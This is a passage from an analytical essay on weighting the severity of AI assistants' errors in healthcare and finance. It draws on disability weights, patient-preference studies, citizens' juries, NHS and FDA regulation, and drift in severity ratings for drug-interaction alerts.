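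Some of the difference is probably noise. For example, respondents ranked moderate loss of sight as worse than blindness, which is hard to explain by local values. Neethling and colleagues also tried a second method, the time trade-off, in which people choose between ten years with a condition and fewer years in good health. The weight for an untreated leg amputation was 0.504 from the paired comparisons and 0.052 from the time trade-off. For a treated spinal injury at the neck, the weights were 0.306 and 0.700. Only 54 to 83 people answered about each condition in the time trade-off, but the choice of method can change a weight tenfold in the same suburb, so it matters at least as much as the difference between countries.

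The global team hasn't changed its approach. *Global, regional, and national incidence, prevalence, and years lived with disability* says the team would use global average weights for international comparisons even if communities turned out to differ, though country studies could use local weights. This is reasonable because comparing countries requires a common unit, but a hospital choosing an assistant for its own patients doesn't need one.

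### Blindness and neck pain

Blindness had a weight of 0.60 in the expert panel's list but only 0.195 in the 2012 survey, below severe neck pain at 0.221. Flinders University's *Blindness more than a pain in the neck* (2013) reports that eye specialists pointed out this ranking and noted that people regularly name blindness and cancer as the two things they fear most.

Braithwaite, Taylor and colleagues, in *Does blindness count?*, collected the weights from eight studies. Seven of them specify how many people answered:

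| Study | Who answered | What the question was about | Weight for blindness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global, 1996 | 10 medical experts | Disability | 0.60 |
| Netherlands, 1997 | 38 medical experts | Disability | 0.43 |
| Burkina Faso, 2002 | 39 lay people, 17 health workers | Disability | 0.36 |
| Estonia, 2009 | 25 medical experts | Disability | 0.48 |
| Global, 2012 | 30,230 members of the public | Health | 0.195 |
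| Four European countries, 2015 | 30,660 members of the public | Health | 0.173 |
| Global, 2015 (includes the two above) | 60,890 members of the public | Health | 0.187 |

The lower weight for blindness in the public surveys doesn't necessarily mean that the public takes blindness less seriously than experts do, because the question changed along with the respondents. The expert panels judged how far a condition limits what people can do, while the public surveys asked who is healthier. Braithwaite and colleagues consider this the most important reason for the fall, and quote what blind people often say: "I am not sick, I just can't see!" The Burkina Faso study gives this explanation a little support, since most of its respondents were lay people and its weight was still nearly twice the later figures, but it was tiny and used a different method.

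Someone can dread going blind and still regard a blind person as healthy, so the public may not have contradicted itself. Salomon and colleagues measured loss of health rather than loss of well-being, partly because they expected people in different societies to agree more about health. They accept that this choice may have lowered the weight for blindness. Four of the five eye specialists who wrote *Does blindness count?* were also among the many co-authors of the 2012 study, so even people who worked on it disagreed about what they should have asked the public.

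Wording had a similarly large effect on the weight for deafness. After criticism, the team rewrote the description to make the social isolation more explicit, and the weight rose from 0.09 to 0.32. The team kept the same description of blindness, and its weight hardly changed. Wording could easily distort a survey about a bank's assistant in the same way, because "the customer pays £60 in late charges" and "the customer pays £60 in late charges and can't get a mortgage for two years" may describe the same failure.

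These changes matter because health organisations use the weights to decide what to fund. Braithwaite and colleagues cite an estimate that cataract surgery at a hospital in India had saved the equivalent of 2,599 healthy years under the old weights and only 156 under the new ones. Lowering the weight for blindness from 0.60 to 0.195 accounts for most of that fall, but on its own it would reduce the figure only to about 845. The figure of 156 also depends on counting the patients as moderately impaired, with a weight of 0.033, instead of blind. The seriousness of an AI assistant's errors likewise depends on the class someone assigns them to as well as the weight of that class.

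The World Health Organization did not endorse the new weight for blindness and proposed 0.338 instead. Eye specialists have an interest in a high figure, since it gives their patients higher priority, but their objection seems right for most practical purposes. Someone who wants to know how bad it is for an assistant to cause blindness should ask people what they would least like to happen to them, rather than who is healthier. The question about health also makes no sense for financial harm.

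### A missed disease against a false alarm

Disability weights can give a rough measure of how serious an assistant's errors are when it decides whether to refer patients. Salomon and colleagues' 220 conditions include anxiety about a diagnosis, which has a weight of 0.054 and is close to the harm a false alarm causes. For example, a needless referral might cause two weeks of this anxiety, while a missed warning sign might lead to a stroke whose effects last ten years.

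| Outcome | Disability weight | Duration | Healthy years lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needless referral | 0.054 | 2 weeks | 0.0021 |
| Stroke with mild lasting effects | 0.021 | 10 years | 0.21 |
| Stroke with severe lasting effects | 0.539 | 10 years | 5.39 |

The missed sign is about 100 times as bad as the false alarm if the stroke is mild and about 2,600 times as bad if it is severe. These ratios depend heavily on how long each harm lasts. Day for day, the public rated worrying about a diagnosis as worse than the mild after-effects of a stroke. The calculation leaves out the nurse's time and the risk of unnecessary treatment, both of which make false alarms worse. A choice experiment like the one about allergies could include both, because patients would see them in the description of each assistant.

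Professionals and patients might well give different answers. Neethling and colleagues describe a study in Zimbabwe that compared rankings of 22 conditions. The local health professionals' ranking correlated at 0.91 with the global experts' ranking, but at only 0.34 with the local public's. Another study asked 241 people in 14 countries, including health professionals, policy makers, disabled people and their carers, to rank 17 conditions. Rankings differed significantly between countries for 13 of the conditions, but between the four kinds of respondent for only five. With about 17 people per country, the study could have missed smaller differences between professionals and patients. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that doctors everywhere share one view and patients another.

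People who have a condition know most about it, but many adapt to it. Someone who lost a leg ten years ago may rate their health as good, and Salomon and colleagues mention the worry that weights based on such answers would be too low. Gabbe, Lyons and colleagues (2016) still based weights on patients' answers in *Disability weights based on patient-reported data from a multinational injury cohort*, using standard health questionnaires from 29,770 injured people. One advantage is that nobody has to imagine an injury from a 35-word description. For an assistant's failures, this method would probably work best for common harms with many survivors, and it can't cover deaths.

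Patients also disagree with one another. *Leveraging patient experience data to guide medicines development, regulation, access decisions* describes a study of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, in which preferences varied among patients and the professionals who cared for them sometimes valued treatment results differently. In *Patient‐Focused Drug Development Methods for Benefit–Risk Assessments*, Holmes, Plumpton and colleagues (2018) applied patients' weights from choice experiments to the results of epilepsy drug trials, and compared the resulting ranking of drugs with the purely clinical one. A hospital could do the same with AI assistants by applying its own patients' weights to the error counts from a published test.

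### The obesity device

In January 2015 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a new device to treat obesity and, for the first time, considered evidence about the trade-offs patients prefer when making such a decision. *Giving Patients a Voice in Regulatory Decisions* is RTI's account of the research it did with FDA staff to produce that evidence.

The FDA's device centre surveyed 540 people with obesity about the trade-offs they would accept between a treatment's effectiveness, safety and other features, according to BioCentury's *FDA integrating patient preference into device decisions*. The researchers then built a tool that estimates the smallest weight loss a patient would accept from a device. Ho, Gonzalez and colleagues published the study in *Incorporating patient-preference evidence into regulatory decision making* (2015).

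Such a tool needs only the ratio of two coefficients. Suppose, with invented figures, that each percentage point of body weight lost makes a device more attractive by 0.08, and each percentage point of risk of a further operation makes it less attractive by 0.12. It then takes 0.12/0.08, or 1.5, points of weight loss to offset each point of risk. A device with a 4% risk of another operation would need to reduce a patient's weight by at least 6%. The reviewers can compare that minimum with the weight loss in the device's trial.

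This division of labour is attractive. Patients said what trade-offs they would accept, the facts came from the trial, and the regulator made the decision. The regulator also sponsored the survey, so there is no worry that a manufacturer chose the questions to suit its product.

Approving an obesity device can be right even if only a fifth of patients would accept its risks, because the rest can refuse it. But patients usually can't refuse the threshold at which a hospital's assistant passes them to a nurse, so the willingness of some patients to take a risk is a poor reason to impose it on everyone.

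Regulators were slow to use preference evidence again. *Integrating the Voice of the Patient Into the Medical Device Regulatory Process* counted only five completed device decisions that had included it by 2020, and attributed this partly to uncertainty about how to design a suitable study and a lack of standards for choosing a method. Whichello, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Discrete choice experiment versus swing-weighting*, also note that there is little evidence on how the methods compare. They gave 459 Dutch adults with diabetes two exercises about the same glucose monitors.

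FDA's *Incorporating Voluntary Patient Preference Information Over the Total Product Life Cycle* (2026) might help. The final version, announced on 30 March, replaces guidance from August 2016 that dealt mainly with the approval of higher-risk and novel devices. It also covers trial applications, enforcement decisions and the lighter review that most devices get, and advises companies on when to involve patients in designing a study.

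The FDA's guidance binds neither companies nor the agency. A developer whose assistant counts as a medical device could submit a study of patients' severity weights, but it could also choose not to run one, or presumably run one and withhold an awkward result. The FDA says that industry now sponsors more of these studies. University researchers also produce them. In *Preferences for Attachment Devices for Individuals with Lower-Limb Loss*, Wilson, Garibaldi and colleagues (2025) ran a choice experiment on ways of attaching artificial legs to inform the FDA's decisions.

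Drug regulation is slightly behind device regulation in using preference studies. *Patient Preferences in Regulatory Benefit-Risk Assessments* reports that the FDA's drug centre at first preferred a more qualitative approach, such as working with a patient group on muscular dystrophy, while the device centre ran its experiment. An international council that harmonises drug rules endorsed a draft guideline on preference studies in November 2025, and the FDA published it as draft guidance in February 2026 under the title *E22 General Considerations for Patient Preference Studies*.

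### What lay people say about AI harms

Researchers have begun to ask the public about harm from AI, but often in ways that don't produce severity weights. In *PluriHarms* (2026), American participants recruited online rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was and answered 60 questions about their values, empathy and knowledge of AI. The results can show which people tend to see harm in which prompts. But the ratings cover users' requests to an AI system, not the damage caused by the system's mistakes.

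*ECHO* (2025) asks people to pick up to two kinds of harm that might follow from a short scenario. It keeps the harms that at least half of the respondents chose, or the most popular ones if none reached half. This works for finding obvious harms but is likely to miss harms that mainly one group notices. For example, if 60% of respondents pick lost money and 15% pick the exclusion of people who can't read English well, the results leave out the second harm.

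Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, come closer to a weight. They wanted to compare policies against AI harms in the media, such as political manipulation. Lay people read short stories about these harms and rated each from 1 to 5 for severity and from 1 to 5 for magnitude, meaning how many people it affected. The researchers then adjusted a language model's instructions until its ratings resembled the public's. The model rated each story as first written and again after a rewrite that put a policy into force, and the researchers scored the policy by how far severity and magnitude fell:

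benefit = 0.65 × fall in severity + 0.35 × fall in magnitude

The model's ratings stood in for the public's, but the researchers chose 0.65 and 0.35 themselves. They cite earlier work that treats severity as more important, and say that other analysts could choose weights according to their own values. The choice can decide the result. Suppose one policy lowers severity by 2 points and magnitude by 1, while another lowers severity by 1 and magnitude by 2.5. The first wins at 0.65, by 1.65 to 1.53, but the second wins whenever severity has a weight below 0.6. (The paper also rescales each score before combining them, which this example ignores.)

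The lay raters agreed very little. In the first set of 234 stories, with six or seven raters each, average reliability was 0.07, lower than for any of the eight factors the three psychiatrists rated, though the statistics may not be directly comparable. Barnett and colleagues then recruited 109 Americans to rate 18 stories, which gave about 36 ratings per story. If 0.07 is the reliability of a single rater, the average of seven ratings has a reliability of about 0.35 and the average of 36 about 0.73. As with the psychiatrists, though, raters can remain divided even when their average is stable.

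Barnett and colleagues found no significant differences between demographic groups in this sample. But only 13 of the 109 participants (about 12%) were Black. A survey of that size would detect only very large differences, so the result shouldn't ease concerns about minorities.

None of these three studies asked patients or bank customers to weigh one assistant failure against another. The allergy experiment described earlier would do so, and it needs no new method because researchers already run choice experiments on glucose monitors and artificial legs.

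### What 272 experts said

In a far larger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk on a severity scale from negligible to catastrophic over three rounds in late 2025. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. The five risks rated most severe had averages from 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5 and included dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and false information.

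The procedure is better than asking people once and alone because it gives experts a chance to discover that they have understood a question differently. The lay raters in Barnett and colleagues' study had no such chance, so their low agreement is weak evidence of whether the public is less capable of this kind of judgement.

The scale contains large value judgements. "Catastrophic" means more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which equates one death with $100,000. "Substantial" means 1 to 99 casualties or $1 million to $100 million in losses, which equates one casualty with about $1 million at the top of that class. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the definitions within a class may not be equivalent, and used the best framework they could find. The experts could not correct this by voting, because the exchange rate between casualties and money was already built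 into the scale.

The severity scale is also meant for national and global disasters, so a hospital assistant that caused 99 deaths would be rated only "substantial", the same as one that caused a single death. Overreliance and unsafe use, the listed risk closest to a patient or customer acting on a bad answer, ranked 20th of 24 for severity but eighth when the experts named the three risks that worried them most. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may have weighed concerns that the severity scale doesn't fully capture.

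The experts judged AI users and other affected people to be the most vulnerable to nearly every risk, and finance to be one of the most vulnerable sectors. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but had no influence on the data or the analysis. The experts gave affected people little responsibility for reducing the risks, because they have little power to do so. That is a fair reason not to expect patients to prevent an assistant's mistakes, but it doesn't justify excluding them from decisions about how serious those mistakes are.

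### Getting the right people into the survey

A choice experiment for a hospital would first have to make sure that respondents understand the questions. Many people find it hard to compare 2 in 1,000 with 4 in 1,000. A common check is a question in which one assistant is better in every way, since anybody who picks the other has misread it or stopped paying attention. Barnett and colleagues dropped six of their 115 recruits for failing attention checks, and *PluriHarms* placed three such checks among its prompts.

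But dropping people who fail a comprehension test is likely to exclude patients with little schooling or poor English, and an assistant may well make more mistakes with these patients. Reading the questions aloud and testing the wording beforehand, as Salomon and colleagues did in the countries where they interviewed people face to face, keeps more of them in the survey. Online panels are cheaper, but they leave out patients who can't use the hospital's website.

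Surveys need to recruit extra people from small groups. If 5% of patients have serious allergies, a random sample of 540, the size of the obesity survey, will contain about 27 of them. If half of those 27 choose a given assistant, the true share could plausibly be from 31% to 69%. Recruiting 200 patients with serious allergies would narrow that range to between 43% and 57%. The hospital should then publish this group's weight separately. If it scales their answers back down to 5% of the total and reports only a single average, the extra interviews will barely change the result.

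## Citizens' panels, consultations and other deliberation

In a choice experiment, each person spends a few minutes alone answering questions that somebody else wrote, and researchers decide how to use the answers. Deliberation demands more of people but gives them more influence. A small group hears from experts, questions them and argues for hours or days before making a recommendation. Like survey respondents, panel members can say that a missed allergy is worse than a needless warning, but they can also object that the hospital's severity scale puts a death in the same class as an injury that heals slowly.

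A public consultation lets people comment on the rule too, but usually nobody briefs them or brings them together. Most people who reply already know and care about the subject.

### How NICE put numbers on severity

Britain's longest experience of consulting the public about severity is with the severity of illness, which means how badly off a patient is without a new treatment. The severity of an error means how much damage the error does. Giving a dying patient the wrong drug is a mild error if it causes only a brief rash, even though the patient's illness is severe.

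The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the NHS on which treatments are worth their cost. In 2008 it asked its Citizens Council, 30 members of the public who broadly reflected the population, whether it should take the severity of a disease into account. Most members said yes. They preferred NICE's committees to consider severity alongside the evidence on cost and benefit, rather than build it into the calculation.

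NICE eventually built severity of illness into the calculation. From 2009 it gave extra weight to treatments that extended life for people expected to die within about two years. In 2022 it replaced that rule with severity modifiers, which multiply a treatment's benefit by 1, 1.2 or 1.7. The modifier depends on how much healthy life patients lose under existing care, compared with other people of the same age and sex. NICE measures this loss in quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in poor health as less than a full year.

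| Healthy years lost | Share of remaining healthy years lost | Modifier |
|---|---|---|
| Under 12 | Under 85% | 1 |
| 12 to under 18 | 85% to under 95% | 1.2 |
| 18 or more | 95% or more | 1.7 |

NICE uses whichever column gives the higher modifier. A young patient who expects 30 healthy years instead of 50 has lost 20, so the modifier is 1.7 even though that is only 40% of the total. An old patient who expects 0.2 healthy years instead of 6 has lost only 5.8, but that is 97% of the total, so the modifier is also 1.7.

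Suppose a drug costs £45,000 for each healthy year it adds, and the limit is £30,000. A modifier of 1.2 lowers the cost to £37,500 per weighted year, which is still over the limit, while a modifier of 1.7 lowers it to about £26,500, so the drug passes.

The Council's answer gave NICE a public reason to count severity, but the Council didn't set the weights. Under the end-of-life rule, committees could in effect accept about £50,000 per healthy year instead of £30,000, a ratio of roughly 1.7. NICE chose the new modifiers and cut-offs to give about as much extra weight overall as the old rule had. That kept spending under control, but it doesn't establish that the public thinks a year of life for the most severely ill is worth 1.7 times as much as a year for other patients. A hospital would be doing something similar if it asked a panel whether missed emergencies matter more than false alarms,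 then let its finance department pick the ratio.

### Juries on accuracy and explanation

In a 2021 study by van der Veer and colleagues, two British citizens' juries, each with 18 people, spent five days comparing three AI systems. The most accurate system could not explain its decisions, and the least accurate could explain them fully. Jurors chose a system for each of four uses: diagnosing strokes, matching kidneys to patients, screening job applicants and making a criminal justice decision.

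The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, helped commission citizens' juries that weighed accuracy against explanation in four cases where AI makes decisions. In the two health cases, jurors favoured accuracy. In the other two, they valued explanation at least as much, partly because someone turned down for a job could learn from the reasons. The health results were a useful correction for professionals, who often assume that patients badly want explanations. The regulator drew on the juries for its 2020 guidance on explaining AI decisions, which tells organisations to consider the context.

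A single accuracy figure counts all errors equally. Assistant A from the earlier example makes 64 errors in 1,000 conversations and B makes 30. If no conversation contains more than one error, A is 93.6% accurate and B is 97%. Jurors who wanted accuracy would pick B, although B makes more than twice as many severe errors. The juries could not say whether they would accept more severe errors in exchange for fewer errors overall, because their options did not distinguish between missing a stroke and suspecting one that wasn't there.

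### The National Commission

The largest recent exercise had a broader remit. The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise it on future rules. Over the following year the Commission heard from more than 12,000 people, according to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint to accelerate* (2026). Most of them did not deliberate. For example, 363 people joined an hour-long webinar live, and they and others sent in 180 questions.

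The Commission's call for evidence drew 761 responses. It asked, among other things, whether current regulation is too loose or too restrictive:

| Respondents | Somewhat or too loose | Somewhat or too restrictive |
|---|---|---|
| Patients and the public | 77% | At most 23% |
| Healthcare professionals | 52% | 37% |
| Healthcare providers | 38% | 48% |
| Industry | At most 35% | 65% |

With differences this large, the overall result depends on who replies. If 200 members of the public and 100 companies answered, between 51% and 63% of respondents would call the rules loose, compared with between 26% and 49% if the numbers were reversed. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* reports that 73% of respondents doubted that the framework ensures safety, but headline totals like this are weak evidence of opinion in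 the country as a whole.

The Commission also paid for smaller discussions with people whom consultations tend to miss. The charity National Voices ran three two-hour online workshops in March 2026 with 26 people: 11 aged 16 to 25, nine unpaid carers and six people with a learning disability. The participants discussed an AI scribe, an AI system that triages patients and books appointments, and a diagnostic tool.

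Participants decided whether to accept AI based on what would happen if it went wrong, whether someone could spot and correct the mistake, and who would suffer. These criteria are sensible, and most risk matrices omit the last one. People with a learning disability wanted a much stricter limit on errors than the other groups and set "red lines" around high-stakes decisions. Six people are too few to show what everyone with a learning disability thinks, but they can alert a hospital to a danger its staff overlooked.

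Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities for* describes a longer deliberation, held as three workshops in York, Milton Keynes and Cardiff between March and April 2026. The 78 participants broadly reflected the wider population. They put accuracy first, and generally expected an AI tool to be at least as good as the relevant clinician would be with enough time. They valued speed only once accuracy and human oversight were in place, and accepted lighter rules for administrative tasks than for diagnosis.

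The Commission's separate poll, which involved no deliberation, found that many people expect AI to match or beat the best professionals, and that a consistent minority think it will never be safe enough. Time and information may have made the workshop participants somewhat less demanding, but this is only a guess because the two exercises asked different questions.

Thornton, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care*, report the findings of the workshops for the Health Foundation, a charity. One of the five principles from the workshops is that AI should not lead to worse care for any group, which works like the minimum protection discussed earlier. The workshops did not produce a ratio between one kind of error and another, as that was not their task.

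The Commission published its recommendations on 10 September, and the government has accepted all 44, according to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026). MHRA links two of them to the public workshops: continuous monitoring of AI devices, and a new expectation that patients will know when AI plays a part in their care. The link is easier to believe for the expectation about patients, because doctors and companies also wanted continuous monitoring and the Commission might well have recommended it anyway.

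The public's future role in these decisions is less definite. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* lists patient and public engagement among the recommendations, and MHRA's *What the National Commission's recommendations mean for you* (2026) describes stronger opportunities for people to have a say in how AI is used. Neither describes a way for patients to help set a severity scale.

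The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare has evidence that a scale for rating the seriousness of AI failures is needed. For its review of AI harms, the Health Foundation screened 267 publications, included 16 studies and interviewed four experts. It found that no existing framework adequately helps regulators prioritise risks in a way that reflects the needs of patients, the public and the health system. It called for more research that directly involves patients.

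### The review of the NHS safety standards

NHS England has been reviewing DCB0129 and DCB0160, the standards under which suppliers and hospitals choose their own acceptable levels of risk. The review is the most obvious opportunity to involve patients in that choice.

It began with 11 focus groups between January and July 2025. NHS England lists the participants as manufacturers, health and care providers, clinical safety officers and industry experts, and doesn't mention patients. The participants wanted the standards to remain mandatory, with stricter requirements for riskier products. They called the standards' focus on patients essential and identified AI as a serious gap.

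A public consultation then ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026. The introduction calls it "primarily a technical consultation" for people who already know the standards, but adds that NHS England is keen to hear from others. The NHS England consultation page lists only "Suppliers" as its audience.

Patients come up in question 37 of 41, which asks to what extent, "if at all", the NHS should inform or engage patients and the public in how the standards keep technology safe. "If at all" may just be a survey writer's habit, since question 40 also uses it about reviewing the standards regularly, but it sounds dismissive here.

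The question is in the third part of the questionnaire, which is optional and covers guidance and support. NHS England tells respondents that any changes to the requirements themselves will probably follow from answers to the second part. Even if every respondent to question 37 asked for patients to help set acceptable risks, the result might only be guidance that hospitals could ignore.

A patient group could make the same request under question 19, in the second part, which covers missing requirements. But respondents are also asked for the proposed wording and the section where it should go. Providing both is easy for a supplier's regulatory team but could take a small charity days.

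*My submission to the national review of clinical risk management standards* (Flashman, 2026) argues for including patients in the framework. Flashman, chief digital officer of the charity Patient Safety Learning, notes that organisations decide on their patients' behalf how much remaining risk to accept. He thinks the standards are the right tool, but that in practice they have become paperwork for winning contracts.

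The outcome could matter more than earlier revisions did. NHS bodies currently must "have regard to" the standards, which is weaker than having to follow them. According to NHS England, future versions will probably use newer legal powers that require compliance and can also bind IT suppliers. NHS England has promised a report on the responses but doesn't appear to have published one yet.

### A permanent panel in finance

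The Financial Services and Markets Act has required the FCA throughout its existence to maintain a Consumer Panel, consider what the panel tells it and publish responses from time to time. The FCA appoints the members, and the Treasury must approve the choice of chair.

The panel differs from a citizens' jury in that its members usually have professional experience of consumer issues and advise on the whole of financial regulation. Unlike a group that meets for a weekend, they can understand a technical proposal without a long briefing and come back a year later to ask what happened. But a person who has fallen behind on a loan may judge the seriousness of a false payment arrangement quite differently from a career specialist in consumer policy.

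The panel also advises the FCA rather than individual banks, and the FCA leaves severity scales to firms. The panel can therefore press for better guidance but has no say in whether a particular bank counts a false arrangement as minor. NHS safety standards don't provide even this limited right to be heard. The Patient Safety Commissioner for England was deputy chair of the National Commission, but the commission was temporary and had no statutory powers.

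### Objections to deliberation

The two juries on AI took up 180 days of jurors' time, not counting the time of organisers and expert witnesses. A hospital can't repeat that for every assistant it buys. But many hospitals face the same kinds of failure, so fifty trusts could share one panel's judgements about omitted allergies and needless warnings, and apply them to different products.

Juries are also small. If 10 of 18 jurors vote in favour, the share of the population in favour could plausibly be between a third and three-quarters, so a jury is a poor way to estimate a precise weight. It is better at finding reasons, spotting missing harms and proposing limits. A survey can then test whether a larger group agrees.

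I find the objection about framing more serious. Organisers choose the experts, the examples and the options, and participants may never notice what the organisers left out. For example, the accuracy juries had to trade accuracy against explanation, although a developer might be able to improve both. Commission representatives helped design the research for the 2026 workshops and could observe the in-person sessions. That probably made the Commission more likely to use the findings, but it may also have steered the discussion towards questions the Commission already planned to answer. Publishing the briefing materials helps, as does letting a patient group and a supplier each add a witness.

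The last objection is that the decision-maker can ignore a panel's advice. NICE followed its Citizens Council on the principle but not on the method. Some freedom to depart from the advice is reasonable, since panel members don't have to find the money or answer for the consequences. The usual remedy is for the decision-maker to promise, before the panel meets, to respond publicly to each recommendation by a fixed date.

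### A workable procedure

Suppose a hospital has to choose between two assistants, A and B. A makes fewer severe errors than B but more minor ones. The hospital could decide as follows.

1. **Choose the cases.** Staff pick about a dozen real failures from the tests, including omissions and false alarms. Clinicians describe the range of likely outcomes for each one, and a patient group can add cases.
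2. **Recruit two panels of 16.** The hospital draws names by lot from its patients and reserves places for those whom errors would hurt most, such as people with serious allergies or little English. It pays everyone and provides interpreters.
3. **Brief them.** Members hear from a clinician, a nurse who handles the false alarms and someone whom a similar error has harmed. The hospital publishes everything they read.
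4. **Ask for limits.** Each panel says whether there is any harm that no group of patients should bear, however well the assistant performs for everyone else.
5. **Ask about the actual choice, in private.** Nobody needs to name a weight. The question is whether avoiding six severe errors is worth 40 more minor ones.
6. **Discuss, then ask again.** The organisers record both votes and the reasons people give for changing their minds.
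7. **Decide and publish.** The hospital announces its choice, both panels' votes, the reasons on each side and the name of someone who will consider challenges.

Using two panels gives a rough check on how the discussion changed people's views. If seven people in each panel favour A at first, and support rises to 14 in both after they hear how often a missed allergy leads to intensive care, the information probably persuaded them. If support rises to 14 in one panel and stays at seven in the other, the change may have more to do with one forceful speaker than with the information, and the hospital shouldn't report the combined 21 out of 32 as the patients' settled view.

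The hospital might still buy B after both panels chose A, perhaps because its nurses can't cope with A's 40 extra minor errors in every 1,000 conversations. It would then have to publish that reason, and patients could ask what it would cost to hire another nurse.

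## Records from systems in use: how severity ratings change

Whichever assistant the hospital buys, its staff will keep grading mistakes for as long as they use it. To see whether the assistant is getting safer, they will probably compare this year's weighted total with last year's. That comparison works only if "severe" means the same thing in both years.

Suppose reviewers find 100 errors in a sample of conversations and class 12 as severe and 88 as minor. If a severe error counts for 10 points and a minor one for 1, the total is 12 × 10 + 88, or 208 points. A year later the assistant makes the same errors, but the reviewers class four of the severe ones as minor. The total falls to 172, an apparent improvement of 17%.

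| What changed | Severe errors | Minor errors | Weight of a severe error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (first year) | 12 | 88 | 10 | 208 |
| Reviewers re-rate four severe errors as minor | 8 | 92 | 10 | 172 |
| The hospital lowers the weight | 12 | 88 | 7 | 172 |
| The developer prevents four severe errors | 8 | 88 | 10 | 168 |

Only the last row describes a safer assistant. Publishing the weight and the counts next to the total would let readers see that the weight had been lowered. Re-rating is harder to spot, because a reader who sees 8 severe errors and 92 minor ones can't tell that four of the minor ones used to be rated severe.

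### Four ways for ratings to drift

Drift is a change in severity definitions, weights or ratings that isn't explained by a change in the harms. An organisation can rewrite the scale, for instance by moving long but temporary injuries from "moderate" to "severe". Reviewers can apply an unchanged scale differently, perhaps because a lower class means less paperwork. The reviewers can change, for instance when a nurse leaves or a supplier updates the AI model that grades failures. The same reviewers can also come to see the same harm differently, as a doctor might after treating someone for it. Of these changes, only rewriting the scale reliably leaves a written record.

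Severity ratings sometimes change because patient outcomes change, rather than because of drift. NHS England's *Policy guidance on recording patient safety events and levels of harm* tells staff to grade the actual effect on the patient and not to speculate about what might have happened, so an error that someone catches in time counts as "no harm". If a hospital's pharmacists start catching more of the allergies an assistant misses, the grades will fall because fewer patients get hurt. That is a real improvement, but it comes from the pharmacists' checks, and the assistant may still miss allergies as often as before.

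### Drug-interaction alerts

Hospitals have long used adjustable severity levels in the software that warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations. A company or public body compiles a database of these combinations and gives each one a level. The hospital decides which levels trigger a warning, and it can often change the level of a particular combination.

The databases disagree a great deal. Shareef, Sridhar and colleagues (*Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy*, 2026) ran 130 prescriptions from a hospital in the United Arab Emirates through three of them. Every prescription included an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents clots but can cause bleeding. Between them, the databases flagged 1,143 pairs of drugs, but all three flagged only 107 of these.

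| Database | Minor | Moderate | Major | Points for missing all 107 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micromedex | 3 | 39 | 65 | 692 |
| Drugs.com | 5 | 78 | 24 | 323 |
| Lexicomp | 14 | 76 | 17 | 260 |

The last column shows the score for a hypothetical assistant that fails once to warn about each pair, with 10 points for each missed major interaction and 1 for any other. A tester who switched from Micromedex to Lexicomp would cut that assistant's score by 62%.

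All three databases gave the same severity class to only 39 of 107 drug pairs (kappa = 0.16). For example, Micromedex rates the combination of the cholesterol drug atorvastatin and the anticoagulant dabigatran as a major interaction that doctors should avoid, while the other two list it as minor, with no action needed. Shareef and colleagues had to fit each database's terms into common classes, which may explain some of the disagreement.

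Definitions account for more of the difference in severity ratings. Kontsioti, Maskell and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity and consistency assessment of three major online drug–drug interaction resources*, compared Micromedex with the British National Formulary (BNF) and the French medicines agency's list. In the BNF, a severe interaction may threaten the patient's life or do permanent damage. Micromedex's "major" class also includes interactions that need medical treatment to prevent serious effects. The French levels, from "take into consideration" to "contraindicated", describe what the doctor should do, not how severe the harm would be. A hospital that replaced one of these resources with another would change its severity scale, possibly without anyone discussing severity.

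Choosing a different resource would also change which harms count at all. The three resources together listed 121,351 interacting drug pairs, but fewer than 6% were in all three. The resources cover different drugs, but even among drugs that all three cover, the share was only about 16%.

*Screening for severe drug-drug interactions in patients with multiple sclerosis* found an even wider gap between two other databases, MediQ and Stockley's. Stockley's rated 37.4% of its interactions as severe, compared with 0.9% in MediQ, and 110 interactions were rated as mild by MediQ but severe by Stockley's.

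Hospitals then make their own changes. *Reduction of clinical support warnings through recategorization of severity levels* (Parke, Santiago and colleagues, 2015) describes a medical centre where a panel of experts reviewed the 201 most frequent interaction alerts and lowered the severity of 99. Overrides, in which staff dismiss a warning and carry on, fell by 6%. Reported medication errors involving significant interactions didn't change significantly. That is mildly reassuring, but the follow-up lasted one month, and staff don't report every error. McEvoy, Sittig and colleagues (2016) concluded in *Variation in high-priority drug-drug interaction alerts across institutions and electronic health records* that interaction alerts were not standardised, so the same prescription could set off a warning in one American hospital but not in another.

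### What an override shows

Panels lower severity levels largely because doctors ignore so many warnings. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* counted 38,409 "very severe" alerts at a large teaching hospital between 2019 and 2021. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of them. When pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. Almost half the alerts were for one combination of two types of anticoagulant.

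The study traces false alarms to software that looked for the two drugs over too long a period and ignored the patient's own test results. Those faults make a warning irrelevant to a particular patient without changing how severe the bleeding is when it happens, so they are not evidence that the "very severe" label was wrong.

Doctors' explanations suggest the same. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides by primary care prescribers who overrode alerts especially often. In about three-quarters of cases, the prescriber said they would monitor the patient or adjust the dose, or that the patient had already tolerated the combination. All three reasons are about how likely harm is, so a doctor can give any of them and still agree that the interaction could be fatal.

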